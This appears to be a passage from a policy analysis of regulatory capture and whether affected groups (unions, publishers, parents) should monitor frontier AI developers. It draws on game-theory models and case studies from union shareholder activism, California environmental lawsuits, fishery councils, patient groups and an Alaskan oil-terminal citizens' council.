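Even among the 2,000, each would like the others to do the work. Olson argued that small groups can overcome this problem with selective incentives, which reward members who contribute or penalise those who don't. A union might offer legal help only to people who pay their dues. The groups best able to offer a monitor are therefore those that have already solved this problem, and they need not be the ones that AI harms most. An established union has an office, lawyers and a membership list, while people whom a chatbot has misled about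 their health mostly don't know one another.

In *The theory of economic regulation*, Stigler (1971) used similar reasoning to argue that industries generally acquire regulation and run it for their own benefit. One of his examples was the American quota on imported oil, which cost consumers about $5 billion a year. He thought informed voters would have rejected it in a direct vote. But voters have hundreds of such policies to learn about, and most of these policies cost each voter too little to justify the effort.

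Organised opposition can limit what a group gains from regulation. Unlike most professions, veterinarians have a concentrated group of customers, livestock farmers, and Stigler found that states with more livestock relative to their rural population introduced veterinary licensing later. He admitted that his results on licensing were not robust. Carpenter and Moss complain that many later economists inferred capture too readily from evidence of who had gained. Stigler's theory is a good guide to who is likely to gain, but it can't establish that they did so by shaping the rules in their favour.

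Frontier developers are a handful of companies with billions of dollars at stake, so their interests are more concentrated than those of any union or parents' association. An organised affected group may be one of the few bodies with both the motive and the means to resist them.

### A game with a captured regulator

The case for giving such groups an official role comes from Ayres and Braithwaite's article *Tripartism* (1991), which they expanded in their book. They propose that a public interest group join the regulator and the company as a full third party. It would see everything the regulator sees, take part in negotiations between the other two, and have the same right as the regulator to sue or prosecute. They use "public interest group" loosely, to include a trade union defending its members' safety and possibly an association of car-rental firms where the law concerns the quality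 of cars.

The argument builds on a game that the political scientist John Scholz used to describe pollution control. A company can comply or cheat, and a regulator can be flexible or strict. If the company complies and the regulator is flexible, the company cuts pollution in the cheapest way and the regulator overlooks technical breaches. In Scholz's example, this removes 100 tons of sulphur and costs the company $2 million. If the company cheats and the regulator is strict, the company spends $3 million and removes only 75 tons. But a company that cheats a flexible regulator cuts its costs to $1 million, and a regulator that is strict with a complying company gets 125 tons removed. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both are worse off if both defect than if both cooperate.

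A company and a regulator that deal with each other repeatedly can keep cooperating, as long as each responds to the other's defection by defecting too. Cooperation breaks down if the regulator stops minding when the company cheats.

Ayres and Braithwaite label the payoffs *T* for exploiting a cooperative partner, *R* for mutual cooperation, *P* for mutual defection and *S* for being exploited. The table uses the common textbook values of 5, 3, 1 and 0 for illustration and lists the company's payoff first.

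| | Regulator is flexible | Regulator is strict |
|---|---|---|
| Company complies | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Company cheats | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A captured regulator values an outcome at *a* times the company's payoff plus (1 − *a*) times its own, where *a* is the degree of capture. If the company cheats and the regulator punishes it, both receive 1, so the weighted payoff is 1 whatever the value of *a*. If the regulator lets it go, the company receives 5 and the regulator nothing, so the weighted payoff is 5*a*. The gain from punishing is therefore 1 − 5*a*, which is negative once *a* exceeds 0.2. In general, the threshold is (*P* − *S*)/(*T* − *S*), where *P* is the payoff to each when the regulator punishes, and *T* and *S* are the payoffs to the company and the regulator when it does not.

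A threshold of 0.2 is low, because a regulator that took no bribes and gave almost four-fifths of its concern to the public could still let the company cheat.

### Why some capture is desirable

A regulator that cares nothing for the company gains by being harsh even when the company complies, because it receives 5 instead of 3. It loses this incentive if it gives the company's payoff a weight *a* above 0.4, since harshness then yields only 5(1 − *a*), which is less than 3. A company that expects fair treatment has more reason to comply, and both sides do better than they would by fighting. Ayres and Braithwaite call this efficient capture.

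With the numbers in the table, though, the benefit never arrives. The regulator stops punishing cheats when *a* reaches 0.2, but doesn't stop being harsh to honest companies until 0.4, so the company cheats. The order depends on the payoffs. If mutual cooperation were worth 4 and mutual defection 2, with the other values unchanged, the two thresholds would swap. A regulator with *a* at 0.3 would then treat honest companies fairly and still punish cheats.

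Since nobody can choose the payoffs, the book relies on professional culture to produce the same behaviour. Colleagues should disapprove both of inspectors who bully companies that comply and of inspectors who let cheats off. The book even recommends that each party give the other's interests a weight of 0.5. That advice is safe only if the company follows it too. With that weight and the payoffs in the table, the regulator would rather tolerate cheating (2.5) than punish it (1), and an ordinary company would take advantage. A company that also gave the regulator's interests a weight of 0.5 would comply with a flexible regulator, because it would value complying at 3 and cheating at 2.5.

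### A third party and its rivals

Adding a third party, such as a public interest group that can prosecute, makes harmful capture less profitable, because the company has to win over both the group and the regulator to avoid punishment. In the table, a company that gets away with cheating receives 5 instead of the 1 it would get from mutual defection, a gain of 4. Suppose that winning over each body reduces its payoff by 1.5. Capturing a lone regulator then leaves a net gain of 2.5. With two groups added, capturing all three bodies reduces the payoff by 4.5, which is more than the gain, so the company is better off capturing none of them.

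The company might still capture the groups, and adding more monitors to watch them could go on forever. Ayres and Braithwaite borrow their answer from the economics of contestable markets. A lone airline on a route may keep its fares low if a rival could easily start flying there. Similarly, a group will be slower to side with the company against its members if they can replace its leaders, or if another group is waiting to take its place. The threat can work even when the rival stays away. In the early 1980s the Australian Federation of Consumer Organizations had the resources to sit on only about 50 of the committees that wrote the country's technical standards. On others it declined a seat "for the time being" and asked for the drafts and minutes, so the committee knew it might still send someone.

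They concede that few real markets are contestable, and that studies of American airlines found evidence against the theory. AI monitoring also looks hard to contest, because a rival can challenge a monitor's silence only if it can find out what the monitor saw, and embedded monitors work from material that outsiders can't read. The proposal addresses this by giving all the group's members the same information as the regulator, which a frontier developer would be very reluctant to accept.

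### When the third party has a price

In the game above, the third party starts with the same payoffs as an honest regulator, and the danger is that the developer will win it over. An affected group has its own interests from the start. Let *b* be the weight that its monitor gives to the group's interests, and 1 − *b* the weight it gives to the public's. Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that the monitor has found a fault and that pursuing the complaint would be worth 10 to the public. The developer offers a concession worth 15 to the group if the monitor drops the complaint.

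Pursuing the complaint is worth 10(1 − *b*) to the monitor, and dropping it is worth 15*b*. The monitor therefore drops the complaint when *b* is greater than 0.4. If *b* is between 0.4 and 0.5, it does so even though it cares more about the public than about its own group.

| Case | Monitor drops the complaint once *b* exceeds |
|---|---|
| Complaint worth 10 to the public, concession worth 15 to the group | 0.40 |
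| Complaint worth 30 to the public instead | 0.67 |
| Concession worth 40 to the group instead | 0.20 |
| As in the first row, but the complaint is also worth 5 to the group | 0.50 |

A rich developer can lower the threshold by offering more. The bottom row suggests that one defence is to choose a group that the fault itself harms. Parents would need a larger inducement to overlook a danger to their own children than to overlook a copyright violation.

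A rival monitor deters the trade only if exposure would harm the group beyond the loss of the developer's offer. Suppose there is an even chance that a rival will publish the same complaint, and that the developer would then withdraw its offer. The threshold stays at 0.4, because the rival halves both the group's expected gain from silence and the public's expected loss. If the group would also lose 10 from exposure, perhaps because it would be removed as monitor, the threshold rises to about 0.67.

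Elections inside the group won't supply that penalty. Ayres and Braithwaite count on members to vote out leaders who betray them, which is reasonable when a leader has taken a bribe. But members who have just received a retraining fund have no reason to vote out the director who obtained it. To deter affected-group capture, both the rival and whoever chooses between the rival and the incumbent have to come from outside the group.

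### Whether the proposal underrates interest groups

*Self-interest and responsive regulation* (1993), an article in *Critical Review*, objected that the proposal took too little account of the many subtle ways in which interest groups exert influence, and was unlikely to make regulation serve the general welfare. The arithmetic supports this objection, because the model assumes that the third party wants what the public wants, so it can't be used to work out what happens when their interests differ.

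Ayres and Braithwaite had foreseen part of the problem. They worried about zealous groups that would attack companies however well the companies behaved, and they discuss a study by Scholz of 34 American states in which safety enforcement was less effective where workers were more involved. They suspected that bad enforcement might have caused the involvement, since the study measured involvement by counting workers' complaints. Their main answer was that exclusion makes groups zealous. They argued that a group with no seat and no information can't tell whether a company is complying, so attacking is its best course, but that a group with a seat will come to prefer tangible gains to symbolic victories. That may well be right about zealots, but a developer can make deals with a group that prefers tangible gains.

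Their argument from bargaining is stronger. Suppose the law sets a standard of 100, the company argues for 80, and the regulator settles at 90. A group with as much bargaining power as the company, asking for 120, would bring the result back to 100. The result would be further from the law than it was without the group only if the group asked for more than 140. So a biased group can improve the result even if its demands are unreasonable. But this works only if the group wants more of what the law requires. A publisher that wants a licence fee is bargaining for something else, and may accept a lower standard in exchange for the fee.

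*Activists versus Captured Regulators* (Daubanes and Rochet, 2013) gives the best reply to the 1993 objection. In its model, activists are biased, badly informed and expensive, but they can still raise social welfare. The regulator ought to order a clean-up whenever the value to society exceeds the cost, but it gives the company's profits extra weight. If a clean-up costs 10 and the regulator counts that cost as 15, it will order only clean-ups worth at least 15, and those worth between 10 and 15 never happen. The threat of a boycott makes the regulator behave as though it were less biased. Under some conditions, the extra clean-ups are worth more than the trouble the activists cause.

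In 1995 Greenpeace called a boycott that forced Shell to abandon its plan for disposing of the Brent Spar, a disused oil platform. Greenpeace had estimated that 5,500 tonnes of oil remained on board, while Shell had said 50. Later audits found between 75 and 100 tonnes.

Daubanes and Rochet assume that no payment can sway their activists, so their result supports monitors that cannot be bought much more than monitors that can. But a monitor that sometimes trades complaints away may still be worth having if it pursues the rest. Carpenter and Moss call capture weak when special interests reduce the benefits of regulation but leave the public better off than it would be with none, and strong when the public would do better to abolish the arrangement or replace it entirely. Capture is a decisive objection to these monitors only where it is strong. How often that would happen is an empirical question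 that *Tripartism* did not answer. The paper described its case as purely theoretical and called for trials to find out where that case held.

### Would the finding change if the stake did?

A finding that suits the monitor's own group is weak evidence of capture, because honest findings often suit somebody. Carpenter and Moss quote the economist Roger Noll's warning that all regulation redistributes income, so anyone who looks for winners is almost certain to find some. The monitor is captured if a change in the group's stake would change the finding even though the evidence stayed the same. Otherwise, the group has contributed its attention and knowledge, which is the purpose of representation.

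Suppose publishers run a monitor whose charter requires it to report whenever a model reproduces private or copyrighted text. The monitor finds that a model recites long passages from novels and, occasionally, from people's medical records. After the developer signs a licence with the publishers, the monitor stops mentioning the medical records, even though the model still recites them exactly as before. This is capture, because only the publishers' stake has changed.

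A real complaint can easily pass the test. Mother Jones's complaint about OpenAI's power to approve monitoring staff would be just as accurate if the lawsuit by the magazine's parent company ended tomorrow. But how much the arrangement matters is a judgement, and the magazine's stake is a fair reason for readers to be more cautious about its view on that.

The test applies to a monitor's conclusions, not its choice of subject. Parents study child safety because they have children, and there is nothing wrong with that. The choice of subject becomes a fault when the monitor has promised to cover a whole domain and leaves part of it out without saying so.

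A monitor's stake and the evidence available to it often change together. A licence might give publishers access to documents that honestly change their minds, so a monitor that changes its conclusion should have to say which new facts led it to do so. A monitor can also appear to serve the public for years because its group and the public happen to want the same thing. A union that reports every breach that endangers its own members will not have to choose between them and the public until a breach endangers only other people.

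## Other industries: when affected groups used oversight for their own ends

Affected groups have held oversight powers in other industries for decades, and some have used them for their own benefit. The best evidence concerns American trade unions that own shares in companies. In 2005 one union federation suddenly lost many of its members, while the companies that employed them carried on much as before. A researcher could therefore study how the federation acted when little had changed except how many of the companies' workers it represented. The evidence on environmental lawsuits, fisheries and patient groups is weaker, mainly because the groups' motives are harder to isolate.

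### How union funds voted after their members left

Shareholders elect a company's board of directors, which supervises its managers. Union pension funds own shares, and the people who run them have a legal duty to protect their beneficiaries' savings. When such a fund votes against a director, other investors may reasonably take the vote as a judgment of the director's work.

In September 2005 six large unions left the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, and founded a rival called Change to Win. They took about 35% of the federation's 13 million workers with them. The workers stayed in the same unions and mostly kept their existing contracts. The leaders had quarrelled over who should run the federation and how much it should spend on politics, and the split seems to have had nothing to do with the conduct of particular companies.

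Agrawal (2008), in *Corporate Governance Objectives of Labor Union Shareholders*, used the split between the AFL-CIO and Change to Win as a natural experiment. He examined how two AFL-CIO funds voted on 10,407 nominees to the boards of 504 companies from 2003 to 2006. At 65 of these companies, most of the unionised workers moved to Change to Win. The funds opposed 45% of nominees at those companies before the split and 29% afterwards. They opposed about 44% both before and after at companies whose workers stayed with the AFL-CIO, and about 31% at companies without unions. After adjusting for other differences, he estimated that the workers' departure made the funds 14 to 18 percentage points more likely to support a director.

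To check whether the boards at those 65 companies had simply got better, Agrawal looked at index funds run by Fidelity, Vanguard and TIAA-CREF, and found no significant change in their votes. This is limited evidence, because the Fidelity fund already supported 98% of nominees and could hardly have become more supportive. His comparison with the carpenters' union is more persuasive. The carpenters had been outside the AFL-CIO and joined Change to Win when it began. Their pension funds then became about 22 points more opposed to directors at the companies where Change to Win now represented the workers. Better boards can't explain why these funds became more opposed to directors while the AFL-CIO funds became more supportive.

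Another possibility is that the AFL-CIO lost inside information when it lost the workers, and so had fewer reasons to object. Agrawal tested this using public records of labour disputes, which the funds could still have known about after the workers left the AFL-CIO. At companies that had accused a union of unlawful recruiting, the funds' opposition to directors fell by 31 to 33 points after the workers left. But at companies accused of refusing to bargain with a union, the fall was not significantly larger than elsewhere, so his evidence against this explanation comes mostly from the recruiting disputes.

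The AFL-CIO rejected the whole finding. Pedrotty's *AFL-CIO Proxy Voting* (2008), written on its behalf, stated that an independent adviser recommended the votes under published corporate governance guidelines, and that any link with union membership was coincidental. The AFL-CIO's *Letter to Ashwini K. Agrawal* (2008) added that he appeared to have misclassified companies with workers in unions on both sides of the split. Agrawal's *Responses to AFL-CIO's Critique of the Agrawal Study* (2008) replied that he counted a company as having switched only if at least 90% of its unionised workers had moved.

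Pedrotty then complained that nobody could replicate the classification, because it relied partly on conversations with companies' investor relations departments, and that Agrawal would not release his data. The complaint about the data was fair, but the conversations probably mattered little, since Agrawal later reported similar results without the few companies he had used them to classify.

The AFL-CIO's better argument was that its adviser had voted the same way for certain Change to Win funds. If so, those funds had also gone easier on companies that employed Change to Win members, which is the opposite of what self-interest would predict. Agrawal answered that the AFL-CIO had not disclosed how large these funds were, and that the pattern might reflect how union funds delegate their votes. That is possible, but it does not fully answer the AFL-CIO's argument.

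Whether this was capture is also debatable. The AFL-CIO's guidelines instructed its funds to consider the job security and wages of the people in their pension plans, as well as the share price. A fund that opposes directors to help those people is arguably doing what it said it would. The votes are harder to reconcile with Pedrotty's public assurance that they followed corporate governance and not union representation. An investor who believed the assurance and copied the votes would have been misled. The votes also had some reach, because the same adviser voted identically for union funds with about $100 billion in assets.

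The version of Agrawal's *Corporate governance objectives of labor union shareholders* published in the *Review of Financial Studies* (2012) adds that union opposition was associated with negative effects on companies' value. The opposition may have harmed the companies, or investors may have read it as a sign of labour trouble ahead.

### Shareholder proposals as bargaining chips

A shareholder in an American company can also put a proposal to a shareholder vote. During the years studied, this required holding $2,000 worth of shares, or 1% of the company's securities, for a year. Most proposals are only advisory, but managers dislike them, especially those about their own pay. The sponsor can therefore offer to withdraw a proposal before the vote in exchange for concessions.

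*Opportunistic Proposals by Union Shareholders* (Matsusaka, Ozbas and Yi, 2016) models how a union might use shareholder proposals to bargain for higher wages. Suppose that filing a proposal takes time and money worth 4 to the union, and that a vote on it would be worth 3. The union would not normally file. But suppose it is negotiating a labour contract, and there is an even chance that managers will offer wages worth an extra 8 if it withdraws the proposal. Filing is then worth 5.5 on average (half of 8 plus half of 3), which is more than 4, so the union files. It can gain this way even if the proposal would not help the company and is unlikely to pass.

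To test the idea, they used the expiry dates of labour contracts. The two sides fix these dates years in advance, so an expiry should not coincide with a sudden decline in how well a company is run. Their working paper covers 256 companies from 1997 to 2013. In a typical year a company had a 22.1% chance of receiving a union proposal, and the expiry of a median-sized contract raised this by 4.7 percentage points. If the company had been through a strike or lockout the year before, the rise was about 18 points.

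The subjects of the proposals also changed. In expiry years that followed a strike or lockout, the chance of a union proposal about executive pay rose by 11.8 percentage points, from a base of about 10%. No other subject showed a clear increase.

Once the researchers allowed for company size, shareholders other than unions filed hardly any more proposals in expiry years. The one partial exception was special interest groups, and Matsusaka and colleagues suspected that some of them were coordinating with unions. This counts against the objection that expiry years simply draw attention to real problems, since any good shareholder would raise those. But a union preparing for wage talks studies the company's accounts closely and may be sincerely annoyed by what it finds about executive pay. It would then file more proposals without meaning to trade them.

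The evidence on wages is mixed about whether unions filed proposals out of honest annoyance or to trade them for higher pay. The researchers looked at 877 labour contracts. When the union withdrew its proposal, annual pay rises were 0.29 percentage points higher than when the proposal went to a vote, against an average rise of 2.81%. On a payroll of $100 million, that comes to $290,000 in the first year. Trading would produce this difference, but a company with money to spare might also settle both disputes more readily. Contracts negotiated alongside any union proposal, withdrawn or not, had rises only 0.04 percentage points higher than the rest, which is not statistically significant. According to the working paper, unions also withdrew a smaller share of their proposals in expiry years (37%) than in other years (47%), which counts against the theory that they file proposals in order to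 trade them.

The final article, *Opportunistic Proposals by Union Shareholders* (Matsusaka, Ozbas and Yi, 2019), reports that other shareholders were less likely to support union proposals from expiry years, and that the stock market reacted badly to them. The market's reaction is weak evidence against unions in particular. *Can Shareholder Proposals Hurt Shareholders* (Matsusaka, Ozbas and Yi, 2021) found that share prices rose when the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial regulator, let companies exclude shareholder proposals, so investors seem to have disliked many of the proposals that companies contested, whoever sent them.

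There is good evidence that unions time some proposals to suit their wage talks, but not that they profit much from doing so. If we take the figures at face value, roughly one in six of the companies that received a union proposal in an expiry year would not have received one otherwise.

Two legal safeguards should have prevented this kind of trading, but unions found ways around both. One requires many union pension funds to have equal numbers of trustees from management and the union, and management's trustees are unlikely to approve a proposal aimed at management. These funds sponsored only 18% of union proposals. Funds that unions control outright, or individuals connected with them, sponsored the rest and accounted for most of the increase in proposals in expiry years.

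The SEC also lets a company exclude a proposal that serves a private interest of its sponsor. In 1994 it allowed Dow Jones to exclude one from its employees' union on the ground that the union meant to influence its negotiations with the company. Since then most union proposals have come from national organisations with no direct part in negotiations, and the SEC now hardly ever allows an exclusion for this reason. In CLS Blue Sky Blog (2015), the three researchers considered a ban on proposals from anyone negotiating with management, but thought it would be easy to evade.

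### Environmental lawsuits in California

The California Environmental Quality Act of 1970 (CEQA) requires public agencies to study a project's environmental effects before approving it, and to reduce serious harm where feasible. No state agency is responsible for enforcing it. *CEQA in the 21st Century* (Smith-Heimer, Hitchcock et al., 2016) points out that the law depends largely on private parties suing agencies that break it. Neighbours, unions and environmental groups have in effect become its inspectors, and they can sue for reasons other than protecting the environment.

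The main critique of this arrangement is *In the Name of the Environment* (Hernandez, Friedman and DeHerrera, 2015), published by the law firm Holland & Knight. It describes unions that sue to obtain an agreement on which unions will get the jobs on a project, and businesses that sue to delay a competitor. One notorious case involved a company that let student housing near the University of Southern California, whose owners called themselves the "Al-Qaeda of CEQA". The company sued to stop a rival's building, then filed eight more lawsuits against the rival's other projects in the state.

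Such suits work because filing one costs only a few hundred dollars, while the delay is expensive for the builder. The trial court can take two years and an appeal one or two more, and banks usually won't lend for construction in the meantime. Suppose a suit would cost a builder $5 million in delay, and a union offers to drop it in return for a labour agreement that adds $2 million to the wage bill. The builder would save $3 million by signing, even if it were certain to win in court.

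Challengers also won nearly half of the cases that led to a published appeal decision. Only about 5% of suits get that far, so this rate is weak evidence about the typical suit.

Hernandez and colleagues examined all 576 suits filed under the California Environmental Quality Act from 2010 to 2012. About 49% challenged public projects with no private sponsor, and transit was the most frequent target among public infrastructure projects. Housing projects were the target of 21% of all suits. Of the challenged projects that could have gone either in a built-up area or on open land, 80% were in built-up areas, where state policy encourages building. Hernandez and colleagues concluded that suits were four times as likely to target these projects as projects on open land.

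That conclusion does not follow, because if 80% of all such projects are in built-up areas, those projects will attract 80% of the suits even when every project runs the same risk. In the San Jose area, 80% of new homes built from 2000 to 2009 were on such sites, according to a study cited by Smith-Heimer and colleagues. San Jose is only one city, but its figure shows why the share of suits needs to be compared with the share of all projects. Legal Planet's *Anti-CEQA Lobbyists Turn to Empirical Analysis, But Are Their Conclusions Sound* (2015) also argued that the data did not support the claim that suits disproportionately target environmentally beneficial projects.

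The rebuttal by Smith-Heimer and colleagues, which the Rose Foundation, an advocacy charity, commissioned, tried to supply the missing total number of reviews. They counted about 195 suits a year since 2002, with no upward trend. From 2013 to 2015 they found 388 suits against completed environmental reviews, out of an estimated 54,726, a rate of 0.7%. They estimated the number of reviews by scaling up state records using data from five cities and counties that hold 13.4% of California's population. Even if the true number were half their estimate, the rate would still be below 1.5%.

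However, a low rate of lawsuits does not mean that abuse is rare. The rebuttal counted a railway and a small block of flats as one project each, without adjusting for size. Its figures also leave out any union that gets its labour agreement by threatening to sue. In Fox and Hounds Daily's *Rose Reports that CEQA's Perfect As Is*, the Holland & Knight side replied that three years of suits in the Los Angeles region alone had sought to block about 14,000 homes. The number of suits behind that figure may have been small.

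Both studies come from people with a stake. The trade publication CP&DR describes Hernandez as a developers' lawyer, and her side objected that two law professors who worked on the rebuttal still represented people who bring these suits. Ethan Elkind, who reviewed the rebuttal before publication, called the Holland & Knight studies slanted but also regretted that there was so little empirical research on the law.

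Unions usually answer that their challenges make projects cleaner, and that construction workers are among the first to breathe the dust. They may often be right. A settlement can include better pollution controls as well as a labour agreement, which benefits both the public and the union. It would be capture if the union dropped a sound environmental complaint once it had secured the jobs. Counting lawsuits can't distinguish these two cases, because it doesn't show what the challenger wanted or what the settlement contained.

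The most useful proposal from Hernandez and colleagues is therefore a modest requirement that challengers disclose who they are and what interest they have. At present they can sue anonymously, often through a newly formed association. California already requires this disclosure from challengers who ask the court to award them their lawyers' fees.

### Fishing interests on the fishery councils

In American fisheries, Congress let the affected group help make the decisions, whereas unions and neighbours could only put pressure on those who did. A 1976 law created eight regional councils to draw up the rules for fishing in federal waters. Some members are state and federal officials. State governors nominate the rest, and the Secretary of Commerce appoints them. *Membership of the Eight Regional Fishery Management Councils in the United States* (Okey, 2003) found that commercial and recreational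 fishing interests held most of the appointed seats, while representatives of the wider public held few. Members had to disclose their financial interests but could still vote on most matters that affected them.

The worst results came in New England. In 1982 the council there dropped its limits on the total catch of cod, haddock and flounder, and relied on gentler measures such as minimum net sizes. By the early 1990s the stocks had collapsed, and an environmental group had to sue to force a plan for rebuilding them. The council had put its members' immediate income ahead of the public's interests and the members' own interests ten years later.

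The fishing industry's seats on the council don't fully explain the collapse. The federal government had encouraged people to buy boats, and federal officials could have rejected the council's plans. Canada's northern cod, which the government managed directly without such councils, collapsed at about the same time. In Alaska, a council with many members from the fishing industry kept to scientific limits and did much better.

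In 2006 Congress changed the law to require each council to set annual catch limits no higher than its scientific committee recommends. The fishing interests kept their seats and still decide how to divide the catch, but they can no longer vote for a total above the scientists' limit. Overfishing has since become less common, probably in part because of the reform. However, a 1996 law had already required plans to rebuild depleted stocks, and some of the recovery began before the limits took effect. Cod in the Gulf of Maine stayed scarce despite the limits, partly because the water had warmed.

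### Patient groups that depend on drug companies

An affected group can also become dependent on the industry it is supposed to watch. Patient organisations speak for people with a particular disease and advise regulators on which drugs to approve and insurers on which to pay for. *Conflicts of Interest for Patient-Advocacy Organizations* (McCoy et al., *New England Journal of Medicine*, 2017) examined 104 of the largest in the United States. At least 83% took money from drug, device or biotechnology companies, and at least 39% had a current or former industry executive on their board.

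When a patient group's largest donor is a drug company, the interests of its members and its donor usually agree, since both want new treatments. They conflict over prices and side effects, and a group that complains about either may lose the donor's money. Members may not notice if the group keeps quiet, since they can't easily tell what it would otherwise have campaigned on.

These figures show that companies have the opportunity to influence patient groups, but not that they do so. Companies may prefer to fund groups that already agree with them, and a group that wants faster drug approvals would probably say so without the money. Testing for influence would require following the same groups as their funding rose or fell, much as Agrawal followed the union funds through the split.

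### Conditions the cases share

In both the union and CEQA cases, the group can cause trouble for the other side whether or not its complaint is sound, and can end it whenever it likes. A manager who faces an awkward vote on pay, or a builder whose bank has stopped lending, will make concessions to end the trouble without asking who is right. Fishing interests and patient groups did not need to threaten anyone, because a council member could vote for a larger catch and a patient group could keep its funding by staying silent.

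All four groups had a public purpose broad enough to conceal a private one. Almost any vote can be defended as good corporate governance, and almost any objection to a building as concern for the environment. The people who stood to lose, such as small shareholders, future tenants and the next generation of fishermen, were scattered or absent and seldom had the information to object. A monitor of AI developers would be in a similar position if its only stated purpose was to promote "responsible AI" and it could both delay a product release and settle its complaints in private.

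Rules about who may act worked poorly in these cases. Unions got around the joint trustees by using other funds, and around the SEC's rule by acting through national organisations. The fishery reform left the interested people in place but limited what they could decide, and it seems to have worked better. However, one reform is weak evidence, and it is easier to state a limit on cod in tonnes than a limit on how far a monitor may soften a finding about a model.

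The harm also depended on how much the group could decide alone. Union funds owned a small fraction of each company and their proposals were mostly advisory, so other shareholders could outvote or ignore them. The measured damage was modest, closer to weak capture than to strong. In New England, fishing interests helped write the rules, federal officials let the rules stand, and fish stocks collapsed.

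## Other industries: when affected groups oversaw well

Fishermen also sit on a council in Alaska that has monitored an oil terminal since 1990. They and their neighbours have generally used it to press for precautions that protect everyone along the coast. They had at least as much at stake as the fishermen of New England, so the better result probably owes more to the council's powers and who else sits on it than to its members' character. Garment workers, farmworkers and miners have also improved oversight, through arrangements that share some of the council's features.

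### An oil terminal in Alaska

In March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Prince William Sound and spilled 11 million gallons of crude oil. Congress responded with the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, whose monitoring provisions are now in the U.S. Code's *Title 33—Navigation and Navigable Waters*. In the Act, Congress noted a widespread belief that complacency in the industry and among the officials who monitored it had contributed to the spill. Congress wanted local citizens to monitor both groups, and modelled this on a similar arrangement at the Sullom Voe oil terminal in Shetland.

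The Prince William Sound Regional Citizens' Advisory Council (PWSRCAC) monitors the terminal at Valdez, where the trans-Alaska pipeline ends, and the tankers that load there. *Community Involvement Versus Big Oil* (Devens, 2000) is an insider's account by the man who was mayor of Valdez during the Exxon Valdez spill and later became the council's executive director. In his account, the council had 18 member organisations. Thirteen were local governments, villages and Alaska Native bodies, and the other five represented tourism, environmentalists, commercial fishing, fish farming and recreation. Each chose its own representative. Government agencies attended but had no vote, and neither did the oil companies.

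A hotel owner, a fishing fleet and a Native village disagree about many things, but an oil spill would hurt them all. None of them could easily use the council for private ends without the others noticing. The council may still lean towards caution, because its members would suffer from a spill but don't pay for the precautions they recommend.

Alyeska Pipeline Service Company, which runs the pipeline and terminal for the oil companies that own them, has little choice but to fund the council. Under the Act, the terminal and tankers need approved spill plans, and the approval lasts only while the companies fund a citizens' council. They can meet this duty by contracting with an existing citizens' group, as long as the federal government certifies every year that the group broadly represents the communities around the Sound. Alyeska signed such a contract in February 1990, six months before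 the Act passed. Devens doubts that it would have signed without a law on the way, since it had rejected similar approaches before the spill. If the contract ended, the law would require Alyeska to fund a new council.

PWSRCAC's *Contract between the Council and Alyeska* quotes a clause that denies the company "any degree of control" over how the council is formed or run. The council's funding is less well protected, because the council and Alyeska renegotiate the amount every three years. It has risen from $2 million a year to more than $4 million, but American consumer prices have more than doubled since 1990, so the council's real budget has grown little, if at all.

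The contract also gives the council the same access to the terminal as state and federal officials. By 2000 it had 17 staff positions, four technical committees and enough money to commission its own research, so it did not have to rely on the company's engineers.

The council has little power by comparison. It gives advice, which the company and the regulators may ignore. The Act bars the councils it creates from suing anybody except over contracts, and PWSRCAC may not spend Alyeska's money on other lawsuits against the company. This weakens the council, but it also means the council cannot offer to drop a lawsuit in exchange for a favour, as unions and businesses can when they sue under California's environmental law. The Act also contains a rule worth copying elsewhere. When an association of industry and government representatives rejects a recommendation from a council set up on the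 Act's standard model, it must explain why in writing within five days.

### What the council achieved

In 1991 the Prince William Sound Regional Citizens' Advisory Council questioned whether the vessels that escorted loaded tankers could tow a disabled one. It planned a study with the shipping companies and government agencies and shared the cost with the shippers. The results led to tighter rules for escorts, and a wider study of tanker risks, finished in 1996, led to new escort vessels. These joint efforts shaped the escort system, but the council can't take sole credit, because a study it published concluded that the state regulator's legal authority had compelled the system.

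The council also spent nearly three years urging Alyeska to capture the harmful vapours that escape while tankers load. Alyeska agreed in November 1993, when federal rules requiring this were about a year away. It then fitted the equipment to two of its four loading berths. The council probably hastened the change, but the approaching rules may have mattered more.

No tanker has had a comparable spill in the Sound since 1989. This is weak evidence for the council, because the 1990 Act also phased in double hulls for tankers and there is now much less oil to spill. The pipeline carried 170 million barrels in 2024, compared with about 744 million in 1988, according to *Trans-Alaska Pipeline* (2025), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress.

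Events since 2022 provide better evidence. The council began reviewing safety at the terminal in June 2022 because current and former Alyeska employees had brought it their concerns, according to The Cordova Times' *PWSRCAC raises concerns about Valdez Marine Terminal* (2023). Vapour leaks also came to light that year on 12 of the terminal's 14 working oil tanks. The council hired Billie Pirner Garde, a lawyer and expert on safety culture who had earlier advised both Alyeska and BP. Despite her past work for Alyeska, her 180-page report found an "unacceptable safety risk" and blamed tight budgets and poor leadership, according to Anchorage Daily News' *Report says safety culture at Valdez Marine Terminal presents unacceptable risk* (2023). She also found that workers feared retaliation.

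Alyeska brought in outside auditors, trained its supervisors and reviewed its maintenance backlog. PWSRCAC's *Two years later* credits the company with many improvements but adds that employees were still reporting safety problems to the council. A captured monitor would have had little reason to commission the report, and even less reason to keep following it up.

By then official oversight had shrunk. Twelve federal and state agencies had once inspected the pipeline through a joint office, which ran a telephone line for worried employees and published its findings. GAO found that the agencies had issued no joint public report since 2007, and that the lead federal agency had cut its staff in Valdez from three to one. After a fire during tank cleaning at the terminal in August 2023, the council asked which agency was responsible for such work. The agencies replied that none of them had authority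 over the whole process. Alaska's two senators requested GAO's audit after the council complained to Congress, and it recommended that the agencies settle their roles and look for gaps in oversight. The council, which had guaranteed funding and was tied to the area, stayed attentive after the officials it was meant to keep alert had become less so.

### Where it fell short

Congress responded to the council's complaint, so MarineLink's *The Potential Benefits of a Regional Citizens' Advisory Council* is a little too strong in arguing that the only "teeth" such councils have are appeals to local public opinion. But a company can still resist a council's advice for a long time, as a continuing dispute over an asphalt liner shows. The liner covers 50 acres beneath the oil tanks and is supposed to stop a leak from reaching the Sound. The City of Valdez says that only 1% of it has been inspected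 in 48 years, and that past checks there found holes. The city and the council want a full inspection and repairs, if not a new liner. Alyeska has said publicly that it would expect a major spill perhaps once in 100,000 years. Alaska Public Media's *Dispute over Valdez oil terminal spill response plan continues* reported in October 2025 that the case was before an administrative judge.

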